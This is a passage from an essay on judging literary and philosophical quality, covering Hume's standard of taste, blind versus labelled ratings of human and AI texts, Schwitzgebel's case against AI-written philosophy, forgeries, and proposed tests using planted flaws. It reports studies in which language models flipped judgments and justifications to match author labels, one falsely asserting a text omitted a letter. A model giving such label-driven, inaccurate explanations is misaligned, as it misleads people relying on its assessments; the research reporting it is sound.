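The defence of lay taste also works better for preferences than for judgments of skill. A reader who likes a beginner's poem more than one from *Poetry* isn't making a mistake. But Lamb's readers also gave the beginners much higher scores for skill, and they may be wrong about that, because skill is partly a matter of fact. Whether a writer can sustain a metre or avoid a forced rhyme doesn't depend on who enjoys the poem. Researchers who ask only for "overall quality" cannot tell whether readers are reporting what they like or judging the writer's skill.

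### Hume's true judges

In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain how taste could be a matter of feeling and yet some judgments could be better than others. He argued that the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, or "true judges". Such a critic needs good sense, delicacy, practice, experience of comparing different works, and freedom from prejudice.

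Hume illustrates delicacy, the ability to notice qualities that others miss, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one detects a slight taste of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Blinding meets only the last of Hume's five conditions, freedom from prejudice, and only in part. A reader who doesn't know the author cannot favour a famous name or penalise a machine, unless she guesses who or what wrote the work. She may still be prejudiced against free verse or in favour of regular rhyme. Paying her or hiding the author's name will not give her delicacy or practice. Showing her two poems side by side helps a little with comparison, but by comparison Hume meant long acquaintance with many kinds of work.

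Blinding can even work against Hume's last condition, freedom from prejudice, because he thought an unprejudiced critic also tries to take the position of the audience the work was made for. An orator's speech, for instance, may seem poor to someone who ignores the listeners it had to persuade. A reader who sees a poem without its date or author, as Richards's students did, is less able to take the original audience's position. Researchers could give the date and hide the name, but this would be awkward with a ChatGPT imitation of Chaucer, because the true date would reveal that a machine wrote it and a fourteenth-century date would mislead the reader.

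Hume's account of practice supports the argument about rereading. He thought a first reading is too hurried for sound judgment, and that some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon lose their appeal. Online participants who read each poem once and score it immediately give the kind of verdict he distrusted. By that standard, the trained writers in the prose experiment were better judges than the lay readers, because they had years of practice and comparison, and they also didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each text.

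Some of this practice can probably be taught. Pacific Standard's *Can You Learn to Judge Creativity?* reports an experiment that trained amateurs to judge the creativity of children's paintings. They had a short lesson on the components of creativity, then rated some paintings and learned what score a panel of experts had given each one. The training brought their judgments closer to the experts', but that doesn't show the judgments became more accurate, because the experts could merely share a fashion.

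Hume's story avoids this problem because the key found in the wine barrel is independent evidence that the two men were right. Judgments of poetry seldom have such evidence. Agreement among experts is not enough, and Hume himself relied on works that had pleased people in different countries and centuries, such as Homer's. AI poems are too recent to pass that test, as are the poems that *Poetry* published in 2013.

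Practised critics can also be confidently wrong. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as saying a molehill is as high as a mountain, but many critics since have valued Bunyan more. He did accept that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, as when a reader prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. A taste for clear, regular verse could be another such difference, provided readers keep it after practice and comparison. That kind of experience may explain why experts preferred human prose to the prompted models' prose, but it may also explain why they preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to human prose, by a smaller margin.

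## What readers do with information about the author

Hiding the author's identity keeps readers from acting on prejudice, such as a conviction that nothing a program writes can be beautiful, but it also deprives them of evidence they could not get from the text, for instance that the writer has worked on the problem for thirty years and has probably checked the references. Some readers also value a human origin for its own sake, as Jen Benka suggested about poetry. A blind comparison removes all of these influences, so it improves some judgments and makes others worse.

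Porter and Machery tested the effect of labels on poems. A later experiment used labels on prose and compared how people and language models responded to the labels.

### One story in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. In the story, a man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets advice from a friend about his clothes. The researchers took 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney, then had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. They gave it instructions as short as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version" and did not select or improve the results.

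Each of 556 people read five pairs of texts. Every pair had one text by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and participants chose the one that better matched the named style. One group was not told who wrote the texts or that AI was involved. A second group saw the correct author labels, and a third saw the labels reversed. Thirteen language models did the same task, judging each pair three times under each condition.

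| Judges | Chose GPT-4's text, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Difference between correct and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Compared with people who saw no labels, those who saw correct labels chose GPT-4 7.5 points less often and those who saw reversed labels chose it 6.2 points more often, which makes a gap of 13.7 points between the two labelled groups. If 13.7% of choices had simply followed the human label and the rest had been the same as without labels, people would have chosen GPT-4 47.7% of the time with correct labels and 61.4% with reversed labels, almost exactly the observed figures. More likely, the labels influenced many people slightly, but in either case most choices would have been the same without them.

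The human label was "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so it signaled literary reputation as well as human authorship. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The shift was about as large each time, but these repeats tested only language models, so some of the 13.7-point shift among human readers may reflect respect for a named author. People who saw labels decided faster, in about 90 seconds compared with 116, which suggests they used the labels to save effort.

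### Praise and blame for the same words

The human participants only made choices, but the language models also explained theirs. In Queneau's science fiction version, a Martian speaks in invented words such as "vrxtz". GPT-4's version moves the story into space, turning the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a "space jacket". Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the labels were correct and dismissed the same words as excessive when Haverals and Martin reversed the labels. GPT-4o Mini admired the imagination in Queneau's version when it carried his name, but found it too absurd for the genre when it carried the AI label.

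The Cockney pair produced one of the largest shifts in the models' choices. Wright used spelling to show the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 when the labels were correct and 35 times out of 39 when they were reversed. People's choices shifted by only 11.6 points on this pair.

A second experiment, in which 14 models judged texts by one another, produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, first with correct labels and then with reversed ones. The models changed their choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether a text obeyed a formal rule, they used that argument to favor different texts 30% of the time, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote each explanation after choosing, so the explanations show how they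 defended their choices but may not show what caused them.

Some of these rules can be checked objectively. A lipogram, for example, avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never uses it, while GPT-4's uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 11 times out of 38 when it was labeled as AI and 23 times out of 36 when it was labeled as human. GPT-4o Mini even wrote that the text successfully left out the letter. People chose GPT-4's version less often with the human label (6 times out of 33) than with the AI label (12 out of 31). With so few people, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more lenient about a rule they could check.

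### Why people mark down work labelled AI

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, studied the reasons with pictures. They chose 30 paintings, all made by AI, and gave each one a random label, "human-created" or "AI-created", for each participant. Since every painting appeared under both labels, any average difference had to come from the label. In the first study, 149 people scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on four questions:

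| Question | Advantage of the human label (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 |
| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 |
| How much money would it be worth? | 0.61 |

The label had little effect on how much people enjoyed a picture, but much more on how they judged its meaning and price. People can enjoy a picture by looking at it, but its meaning and worth may depend on who made it and why. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred original works to identical forgeries, a preference many collectors would call reasonable.

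In the second study, 148 people also estimated how much effort had gone into each painting and rated how far it suggested a story, stirred emotion or had personal meaning for them. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of perceived effort went with a rise in liking of 0.23 points under the human label, about twice the 0.11 points under the AI label. With all these ratings held equal, people liked AI-labelled paintings slightly more, except at the highest level of perceived effort.

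This suggests that an AI label lowers liking partly by making a work seem less laborious and less meaningful. But the evidence is correlational, and liking a painting may lead someone to assume that it took a long time. The evidence also comes from pictures, and readers may judge the effort behind a poem differently because even a human poet can write a good line in a minute.

It is a mistake to mark a work down for lack of effort when judging whether its colours are harmonious, but it may be reasonable when judging how much the work is worth or how much admiration its maker deserves.

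### Schwitzgebel's evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel defended a different reason for caring about the author in July 2026, on his blog The Splintered Mind. His subject was philosophy that arrives by email or as a journal submission, and Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers have limited time and attention, and outside their own speciality they cannot check every detail.
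2. They therefore need evidence about how good a text's arguments are likely to be, both to decide what to read and to decide how far to trust it.
3. Human experts think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects things they are sensitive to without realising it.
4. An expert who only approves a model's text contributes much less, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that she would not have written.
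5. Knowing that an expert wrote a text is therefore evidence that it deserves attention.

Schwitzgebel calls this meta-epistemology, meaning evidence about evidence. He says that supplying it is a growing part of a journal's function, and concludes that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He does not oppose every use of language models in philosophy, or claim that a good argument is worse if a machine wrote it.

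In 2023, he and his colleagues treated experts' difficulty in telling DigiDan from Dennett as an indirect sign of the model's quality. The 2026 argument gives a reason to discount such signs, because two texts can look equally good to a reader even when one is more likely to be right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of experts' papers contain a sound argument but only 20% of a model's do. Suppose also that a reader never objects to a sound argument but notices the flaw in only half of the unsound ones.

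Out of 100 papers by experts, 60 are sound and 40 are not. She catches 20 of the bad ones, which leaves 80 papers that seem fine to her, and 60 of those 80, or 75%, really are. Out of 100 papers by the model, 20 are sound and 80 are not. She catches 40, which leaves 60 that seem fine, and only 20 of those, or 33%, really are. This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If s is the share of sound papers from a source and d is the share of flaws the reader detects, then

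P(sound, given that she found no flaw) = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

| Share of flaws the reader detects | Expert's paper | Model's paper | Author hidden, half from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 57% |
| 90% | 94% | 71% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows the effect of blinding. A blind reader who detects half the flaws should be 57% confident in any paper in which she finds none. That is too low for the experts' papers and too high for the model's. Two identical papers would be equally sound, but a reader who had seen only one would still have reason to trust it more if it came from an expert.

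Readers may also be worse at finding a machine's mistakes than a person's. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes submissions with an AI "sheen" that makes them sound better even though the argument falls somewhat short. If polished prose meant that a reader caught only a quarter of the flaws in a model's paper, the reader's confidence in a paper that seemed fine should fall from 33% to 25%.

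### Do the two sources really differ?

This example depends on the gap between 60% and 20%, and Schwitzgebel asserts such a gap in his third step without measuring it. The best evidence of one comes from another field, management, where the editors of the journal *Organization Science* ran 6,957 submissions through the detection program Pangram. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT while writing quality fell, and manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published in any journal.

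The result supports treating signs of AI as a warning about a typical submission, but it doesn't show that the same research would have been better without AI. Publication is only a rough guide to soundness, and editors may reject a submission because they recognise the prose as AI-written. The people who rely most on AI may also be weaker researchers to begin with.

An anecdote from mathematics supports the same conclusion. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, recalled someone at OpenAI who had generated about a thousand mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten papers were worth reading. That would be an astonishing few weeks' work for a person, but a reader who picked one of the thousand at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one worth reading.

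The gap can also close or reverse as models improve. If 80% of a model's papers were sound and only 60% of experts' papers were, a busy reader using the same formula would start with the model's. Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better, which one commenter disputed, is the step in the argument most likely to go out of date.

### Publication as a substitute for the author's name

Dale Miller accepted that human authorship is useful evidence about an unknown paper found online. But he argued that publication in the journal Ethics is such strong evidence that it hardly matters whether a person wrote the paper. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician replied that even top journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that the author has usually thought about the subject longest.

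The table partly supports each of them. Suppose referees accept every sound paper and catch 90% of the flawed ones. Among published papers, 94% of the experts' and 71% of the model's are then sound, so review narrows the gap from 40 points to 23. A reader who catches half of the remaining flawed papers narrows it further, to about 14 points, provided she doesn't tend to miss the same kinds of flaws as the referees. Miller's point is stronger when the human author is also unknown, since such an author's papers may be sound much less often than a respected colleague's.

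Referees sometimes make serious mistakes. Prindle Institute (2026) describes a published ethics article that a critic later accused of weak reasoning, invented citations and signs of AI involvement. A careful referee can find an invented citation only by looking it up, and readers expect someone else to have done that kind of checking.

Journals also cannot use this reply, because a submission has not yet passed review. In Delo's *Strokovna revija*, a co-editor of the Journal of Controversial Ideas asks why a journal should reject an AI's article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard. If the reviewers are thorough enough, the journal has no good reason to reject it. But the AI reviewers should not see who wrote the article, because labels strongly swayed the models in Haverals and Martin's experiment.

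### A sound argument from any source

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, argue that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy, so its editors should judge a paper by its excellence and not its authorship. They imagine Bob, who wakes to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They say the editors should publish it, and should do so even if he had produced it by dropping his laptop down the stairs.

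In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, Bloom discusses a similar case from the philosopher N. Ángel Pinillos, in which a medical journal rejects a paper because AI made it, even though the paper contains the cure for a deadly disease. Nearly everyone would call that a terrible error.

In both examples we are told the paper is good, which puts the reader in the last row of the table, where the author makes no difference. Schwitzgebel agrees about that row, but his argument concerns a reader who doesn't yet know whether the paper is good. Kris Rhodes made this distinction in a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If an AI has proved it, the proof is worth reading, but an AI's claim to have proved it may not be.

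How easily others can check a claim therefore matters a lot. Matthew Braham pointed out that when a mathematician used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, other mathematicians began checking it, and he asked why philosophers should behave differently. Patrick Lin answered that most philosophical claims have no comparable check. Braham replied that some do, such as the claim that two principles are equivalent. He is right about such claims, and the author's identity should soon stop mattering for them. But when a claim is about which considerations are important, or how to describe a case, a reader may never get beyond the second row.

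Eva and colleagues also allow for limited time. They propose that a human sponsor check each AI paper and vouch for it, in effect supplying the evidence that a human author would otherwise have supplied. They also propose that journals limit how many AI papers they review, for instance by allowing each philosopher to sponsor one a year. A sponsor who can submit only one will choose carefully, which should raise the share of sound papers that reach referees.

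Philosophy & Public Affairs has already published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article — On Purpose* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. He therefore did much more than give the passive approval that worries Schwitzgebel. Readers of the article know that a named philosopher and the journal's referees have checked it, and that a model chose most of the words.

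### Labels that nobody can verify

Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but disagreed that journals should require human authorship. Editors can prove plagiarism by finding the source, but AI writing has no such source. A requirement would therefore depend on authors' promises and editors' suspicions. He feared that well-known authors would be believed, while others would have to write in whatever way a particular group takes to be human.

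The available evidence supports his worry about promises. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports on a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of more than 5,000 journals and a million papers. Most papers with suspected AI text did not disclose it, whatever the journal's policy. The study's method could not reliably separate text that AI had generated from text it had only polished, which means that many of these authors may have used AI just to correct their English. In *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, the editor of E-International Relations recalls that he and his colleagues often could not easily tell the two apart either, and sometimes published such pieces because they contained real insights.

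Gilman (2026), in *Editors Shouldn't Care Whether Writers Are Using LLMs*, adds that authors have a reason to hide their use of AI as long as it saves work, is easy to conceal and lowers their prestige. Readers can then believe an author who admits using AI, because the admission does the author no good, but they have less reason to believe one who claims to have written everything. Suppose a quarter of the papers that experts present as their own come from the model. The reader who catches half of all flaws should then be 67% confident in such a paper, down from 75%. If half come from the model, the label gives her no information and her confidence should be 57%, the same as a blind reader's. Only honest authors who disclose their use of AI are penalized for it.

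This objection is much weaker for the emails Schwitzgebel began with. He knows many of the people who write to him and can judge whether a colleague would pass off a model's text as her own. Journal editors who receive anonymous submissions from strangers can't judge this without giving up some of that anonymity.

### When the author's identity should count

Blinding is right when the text contains everything the judge needs. Anyone can check a lipogram letter by letter, and a reader is the best authority on whether a poem gave her pleasure. Evidence about the author can't improve these judgments, so a label that changes them introduces bias. An author's name also adds no information about a visible feature of the text, so a model is biased if it calls the same invented word imaginative under one name and excessive under another.

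Schwitzgebel is right when a reader is choosing what to read or relying on parts of an argument she can't check, as long as the sources really differ and she can trust the label. A philosopher with fifty unread papers and one free afternoon should use what she knows about the authors to choose among them. Once she has read a paper closely in her own field, that knowledge should count for much less, and the author's reputation doesn't fix any flaw she finds.

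Difficult poems are a harder case, because their quality may become apparent only on rereading. Before AI, a commenter called Meme had assumed that a hard passage by a person would eventually make sense and was worth the struggle, but Meme described losing that trust when reading philosophy by Claude. A reader who knows that Eliot wrote "The Boston Evening Transcript" has the same good reason to read it again. Blinding removed that reason for Porter and Machery's readers, though it may also have kept them from deferring to a famous name.

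A reader who persists can still deceive herself, as Dennett warned about trying to make sense of anything that looks interpretable. Researchers could test whether an author's name helps readers or prejudices them by collecting blind ratings first, then naming the author, correctly for some readers and falsely for others, and asking everyone to reread the poem and explain it. The name would have helped if readers who trusted the author found connections that others could confirm in the text without knowing the name, and prejudiced them if they only gave higher scores.

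## What failing to identify the author shows about the judge

If judges can't tell a machine's text from a person's, that doesn't by itself show that the machine's text is just as good or that the judges can't recognise quality, though some people draw one or the other of these conclusions.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues used guesses about authorship as an indirect test of quality, and expected such tests to provide "a reliable and implicit measure of the quality of AI-generated text". This holds only if the judges can tell better writing from worse, they use that ability when they guess the author, and nothing else in the texts misleads them.

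In 1944, George Orwell wrote about the Cambridge students who had dismissed Donne and praised Noyes. Davis quotes him as concluding that many self-described lovers of poetry have no more notion of distinguishing a good poem from a bad one "than a dog has of arithmetic". Orwell at least had the right kind of evidence, because the students had given their opinions of the poems. Wrong guesses about authorship would support his conclusion only if the poems really differed in quality, the readers knew whose would be better, and they based their guesses on quality.

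If readers know too little about poetry to tell a good poem from a bad one, their failure to identify ChatGPT's poems is not evidence that those poems are good.

Art historians have long had to distinguish between these two abilities. *Connoisseurship* separates skill at establishing who made a work, when and where, from skill at appreciating what is good. Judgments of quality help with attribution so often that people easily mistake them for its main purpose.

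### A hundred pairs of poems

Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs of poems, each with one by a person and one by a machine, and has to pick the person's. She has perfect taste, so she always sees which poem in each pair is better. Because she believes that people write better poems than machines, she picks the better one every time.

Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs of poems, always recognizes the better poem, and assumes a person wrote it. If the person and the machine each wrote the better poem in 50 pairs, she gets 50 right, as she would by tossing a coin. If the machine wrote the better poem in 60, she gets only 40 right, even though she judged the quality of every pair correctly. A second judge can't tell which poem in a pair is better, but she knows a tell that correctly identifies the author in 90 of the pairs, so she gets 90 right.

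A formula shows what the score depends on when a judge goes only by quality. It uses three numbers, each between −1 and 1:

- a is the share of pairs in which the person's poem is better, minus the share in which the machine's is
- b is the share of pairs in which the judge recognises the better poem, minus the share in which she prefers the worse one
- c is the share of pairs in which she credits the person with the poem she prefers, minus the share in which she credits the machine

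If these vary independently from pair to pair, the expected share of correct answers is

P = ½ × (1 + a × b × c)

When the machine wins 60 pairs, a is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. If b and c are both 1, P is 0.40, as in the example. The score is 50% whenever any of the three numbers is zero. We can therefore conclude from a 50% score that the poems are equally good (a = 0), or that the judge has no taste (b = 0), only if we already know that the other two numbers are not zero.

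| Judge | Pairs in which the person's poem is better | Share correct | Real results that fit roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect taste, credits the better poem to the person | 50 | 50% | Lay readers of DigiDan (54–55%) |
| Perfect taste, credits the better poem to the person | 40 | 40% | Poetry test (46.6%) |
| Perfect taste, credits the better poem to the person | 90 | 90% | Dennett experts (77%) |
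| Perfect taste, credits the better poem to the machine | 40 | 60% | Readers of moral explanations (71%) |
| Always prefers the worse poem, credits it to the person | 60 | 40% | Poetry test (46.6%) |
| No taste, guesses | Any number | 50% | Lay readers of DigiDan (54–55%) |
| No taste, knows a tell that works in 90 pairs | Any number | 90% | Davis's rule (88%), Dennett experts (77%) |

The two Dennett figures are the estimates for a test with two options. Several results appear twice because we can't tell from the score alone which description is right, and real judges will usually fit a mixture of descriptions.

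The poetry result is the hardest to interpret. An accuracy of 46.6% makes a × b × c about −0.07. Chen and colleagues found that readers tended to credit people with the poems they liked, so c is positive, and a and b must have opposite signs. Either ChatGPT's poems were more often better and readers tended to prefer the better poem, or the poets' poems were more often better and readers tended to prefer the worse one. Lay readers also ranked beginners' poems above those from *Poetry*, so someone who trusts that magazine's editors would choose the second explanation. The readers' ratings don't settle this, because they too show only which poems readers preferred.

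The Dennett experts did well on some questions for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. Dennett called Chalmers "Dave" and the philosopher Jerry Fodor "Jerry", and 76% of the experts identified his answer to the question about Fodor. They scored 72% on the question about the self and 64% on the one about animal suffering, and in conversations afterwards participants mostly credited the style and content of the answers. Recognizing Dennett's style and content is closer to understanding him, but it still isn't the same as judging how good his answers were.

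On the question about robots with beliefs, 38% of the lay readers who saw it chose Dennett's answer, compared with only 20% of the experts. Two thirds of the lay group had never taken a philosophy class, so the higher score probably doesn't reflect a better grasp of philosophy. More plausibly, the lay readers did not know the early work that had misled the experts, and the shortness of Dennett's answer may have made it stand out. With 47 lay readers and 25 experts, the gap could still be luck.

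Readers of the moral explanations could identify GPT-4's answers and still prefer them to the person's.

### When failure counts against a judge

A judge's failure to identify the author is evidence that she judges quality poorly if the works differ greatly in quality, she knows which author is better, and she bases her answers on quality. Suppose the person's poem is better in 95 of the 100 pairs, and the judge always attributes the poem she prefers to the person. If she gets only 50 right, she probably recognises the better poem no more than 61% of the time, allowing for luck of about ten answers either way.

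The same score is almost no evidence about the judge's taste if the person's poem is better in only 55 of the 100 pairs. A judge with perfect taste would average 55 correct answers and could easily get 50, which is the average for a judge with no taste.

None of the comparisons of poetry or philosophy described so far clearly meets these conditions. Davis compares a real Whitman poem with an imitation and calls the real one "incomparably the better poem." He considers this close to an objective truth, because one could devise measurable criteria that would show the real poem to be richer and deeper. But he hasn't devised them, and he knew who had written each poem. Even if he is right about Whitman, the readers' failure to tell who wrote the poems could count against them only if someone showed the same for most of the other poems. Their guesses also depended only partly on quality, since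 some readers seem to have been looking for signs of nonsense.

In the Dennett test nobody established which answers were better, but the experts did recognise some large differences. Nine of the 40 machine answers were not picked as Dennett's by any expert, and those nine averaged only 1.68 on the five-point scale of resemblance. The two rated least like him both scored 1.20. The first described consciousness as one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe, and the second compared treating chimpanzees humanely with being kind to a stone.

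Lay readers rated the answer about consciousness 3.59 for sounding like a real philosopher, higher than the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average. They weren't necessarily wrong, since a philosopher with other views might have written it. The experts rated it low because they knew Dennett's opinions and the lay readers didn't, but knowing his opinions is only part of what one needs to judge philosophy.

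The experts also missed at least one flaw. Eight of them chose the machine answer about chess computers that Schwitzgebel had failed to cut. On a careful reading, it contains a mistake that few people would make, which is to argue that a computer's internal representations are no more sophisticated than a person's, as though someone had claimed that they were. But the experts were trying to recognise Dennett's voice, so they may have paid less attention to whether the argument had any point.

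Even a clear failure is limited evidence about a judge, because a critic who misattributes one sculpture may be reliable about many others. A piece in the London Review of Books compares the embarrassment of critics who accepted fake Modigliani sculptures to the discovery of a few corrupt or incompetent policemen, which is no reason to think a country can do without police.

### Forgeries and what a viewer can learn to see

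In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman considered an extreme case of failure to tell two works apart. A viewer looks at a painting and a forgery of it. She knows from laboratory tests which is which but can't see any difference. Goodman held that there is nevertheless an aesthetic difference between them for her at that moment.

Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, describes how knowing that one picture is a forgery gives the viewer evidence of a difference she may learn to see. Looking at the pictures then becomes training to see that difference, so she should look at both of them differently. She might, for example, study the brushwork at the edges of two apparently identical hands, which she had no reason to do before.

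Goodman's best example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who passed off his own compositions as Vermeers in the 1930s. The leading experts accepted them, but an informed amateur can now easily tell the two painters apart. The experts saw one unfamiliar picture at a time. Once they accepted a picture, they used it as a standard for judging the next, so each mistake made another more likely. After the fraud was discovered, they could remove the fakes from the group of Vermeers and compare them as a separate group.

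Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, adds that some of what the critics admired was typical of their own decade. The figures in Van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus* have deep-set, hollow eyes, like celebrities in photographs of the 1930s. Critics valued such features without noticing how modern they were. Readers of AI poems may likewise admire habits of present-day writing that will look dated in thirty years.

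These critics came closer to an informative failure than Porter and Machery's readers did. They were specialists who knew how good Vermeer was, and they called Van Meegeren's pictures superb. Later critics have pointed out limp hands and inconsistent lighting, but they knew the pictures were forgeries, which may have made them readier to find fault.

Irvin's main point is that an undetected forgery damages people's taste in other works too. People trust a great artist's judgment and try to learn from her work, so they learn the wrong lesson when a work is falsely attributed to her. A reader who mistakes ChatGPT's imitations for Dickinson's poems will believe that Dickinson always completes her rhymes, and may then think the missing rhymes in the real poems are clumsy.

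An exact copy of a poem is another copy of the same poem, so there can be no perfect forgery of a Whitman poem in Goodman's sense. ChatGPT's imitations are more like Van Meegeren's Vermeers, which were new works in someone else's style. Di Monte (2018), in *Fake*, calls this pastiche, or "inventive" forgery. A reader can see that the imitation and the real poem contain different words, but she may not see which differences matter.

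Following Goodman's argument, we could tell the judge who wrote each poem and have her reread them. She would probably soon notice ChatGPT's rhymed quatrains, but learning to identify ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily make her a better judge of poetry. As Irvin points out, Goodman never claimed that a forgery must be worse than the original. His argument gives us a reason not to treat her failure as permanent, but it doesn't settle whether the poems written by people are better.

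Di Monte objects that the difference we could supposedly learn to see may not exist. Davis's rule answers this objection for authorship, because it picks out a difference that anyone can learn. The objection stands for quality until someone identifies what the imitations lack. Levinson (1996), in *Art, Authenticity in*, makes the related complaint that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with one that is merely relevant to aesthetics.

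Alfred Lessing raised a more basic objection in 1965, denying that being a forgery affects a work's aesthetic value. Dutton, in *Artistic Crimes*, illustrates the position with a painting that has delighted museum visitors for generations, until it is discovered to be a forgery and the museum takes it down. Nothing visible in the picture has changed, so why remove it? On Lessing's view, the forgery lacks only originality, which is a fact about its place in history. By this reasoning, a reader who enjoyed ChatGPT's imitation of Plath would have no aesthetic reason to think less of it after learning who wrote it.

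This is a good reply to someone who lowers a rating only because of the author's name, but a much weaker one to a reader who overlooked something in the text. Suppose she learns that ChatGPT wrote the poem, rereads it, and notices that every rhyme and feeling comes exactly where she expected. She now likes it less because of the poem itself, and learning the author only prompted her to reread it. Lessing could accept that, since his argument concerns works that look the same, and this poem doesn't read like one of Plath's when she reads closely.

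A blind rating also usually can't measure originality as Lessing understood it. He thought a twentieth-century painting in Vermeer's style offered nothing new to the history of art, however beautiful it was. To judge a poem's originality in this sense, a reader needs to know when it was written, which a blind comparison usually conceals.

### A direct test of judgment

A better way to test how well someone judges quality is to ask them about the quality of texts for which there is an independent reason to call one answer right. None of the comparisons described so far did this by planting flaws in the texts.

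Researchers could take a good poem and make a second version with one fault. They could spoil the metre of a line, replace an exact word with a stock phrase, or put two stanzas in the wrong order. In a philosophical paragraph, they could change the meaning of a key term halfway through or delete a step that the conclusion needs. The judge would see both versions and choose the better one. Someone who guessed on 40 pairs would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time.

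Irvin makes a similar suggestion about paintings. She likens a close copy to the control group in an experiment, because small differences between the copy and the original can reveal which features produce the original's effect.

The judge should also see pairs in which the change is harmless, such as one ordinary word swapped for another, and be allowed to say that neither version is better. Otherwise she might succeed just by noticing that the text had been changed. Some of the originals should be written by AI, to check whether she notices faults equally well in human and AI writing. Others should contain deliberate irregularities, such as Dickinson's imperfect rhymes, because a judge who calls every imperfect rhyme a fault knows the rule but may have little feeling for why a poet would break it.

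Checking whether a judge catches planted flaws tests only part of her taste, because a poem can be free of faults and still be dull. Researchers would also need to know how she ranks whole works, and whether her rankings stay the same once she knows the works better.

Each judge could rank ten poems, keep them for a month, and then rank them again. Half of the judges would also get notes that explain difficult words and allusions without naming the poets. Irvin describes how we can come to find a work trite after admiring it, or admire it after disliking it at first. In her account, a viewer may provisionally trust a critic who sees value that she can't, but should withdraw that trust if she keeps looking and never sees it.

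The judge's ranking may change without improving, because she has grown used to the poems or because the notes hinted at which ones the note-writer admired. The researchers should give every poem a note of the same length, then have her rank ten new poems without notes, and rank them again a month later. If these two rankings are closer to each other than her first and later rankings of the original ten were, she has probably learned something about reading poems. If they aren't, the notes may only have taught her what to say about particular poems.

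A panel of experts could supply another standard, as in the Consensual Assessment Technique. Van Meegeren's success shows why the panel's members must work independently. Goodman, in a passage reprinted by Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, describes the expert eye as fallible and always learning, and notes that the works experts use for comparison may change too. Agreement between people with different training, such as an editor who publishes mostly free verse and a poet who writes sonnets, would be better evidence than agreement between graduates of one writing programme. The researchers should score a judge only on poems that such experts agree on.

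Judges should also give reasons, and someone who knows neither their verdicts nor who wrote the texts should check those reasons against the texts. A claim that the seventh line breaks the metre is easy to check. If one judge says a poem makes no sense and another disagrees, the second can write a paraphrase, and the checker can look for lines that contradict it. GPT-4o Mini would have failed this check when it praised a text for leaving out a letter that appeared in it nine times.

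A judge who gives correct reasons may not have relied on them, since people can find good reasons for a verdict they have already reached. Researchers can reduce this doubt by planting a flaw in one version of a poem. A judge who prefers the undamaged version and points to the altered line has almost certainly seen what is wrong with the other one.

The researchers should ask about authorship last, after collecting everything else. They could then estimate all three numbers in the formula and predict how often each judge should identify the author from quality alone. Suppose the experts prefer the person's poem in 70 of 100 pairs, so a is 0.4. A judge recognises the better poem 80% of the time (b = 0.6), and she credits the person with the poem she prefers 90% of the time (c = 0.8). Her expected score is

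½ × (1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.60

We would therefore expect a judge with good taste to identify the author correctly only 60% of the time, which could easily look like guessing in a small study. If she got 85% right, most of her success would have come from clues unrelated to which poem was better.

### Training models on people's ratings

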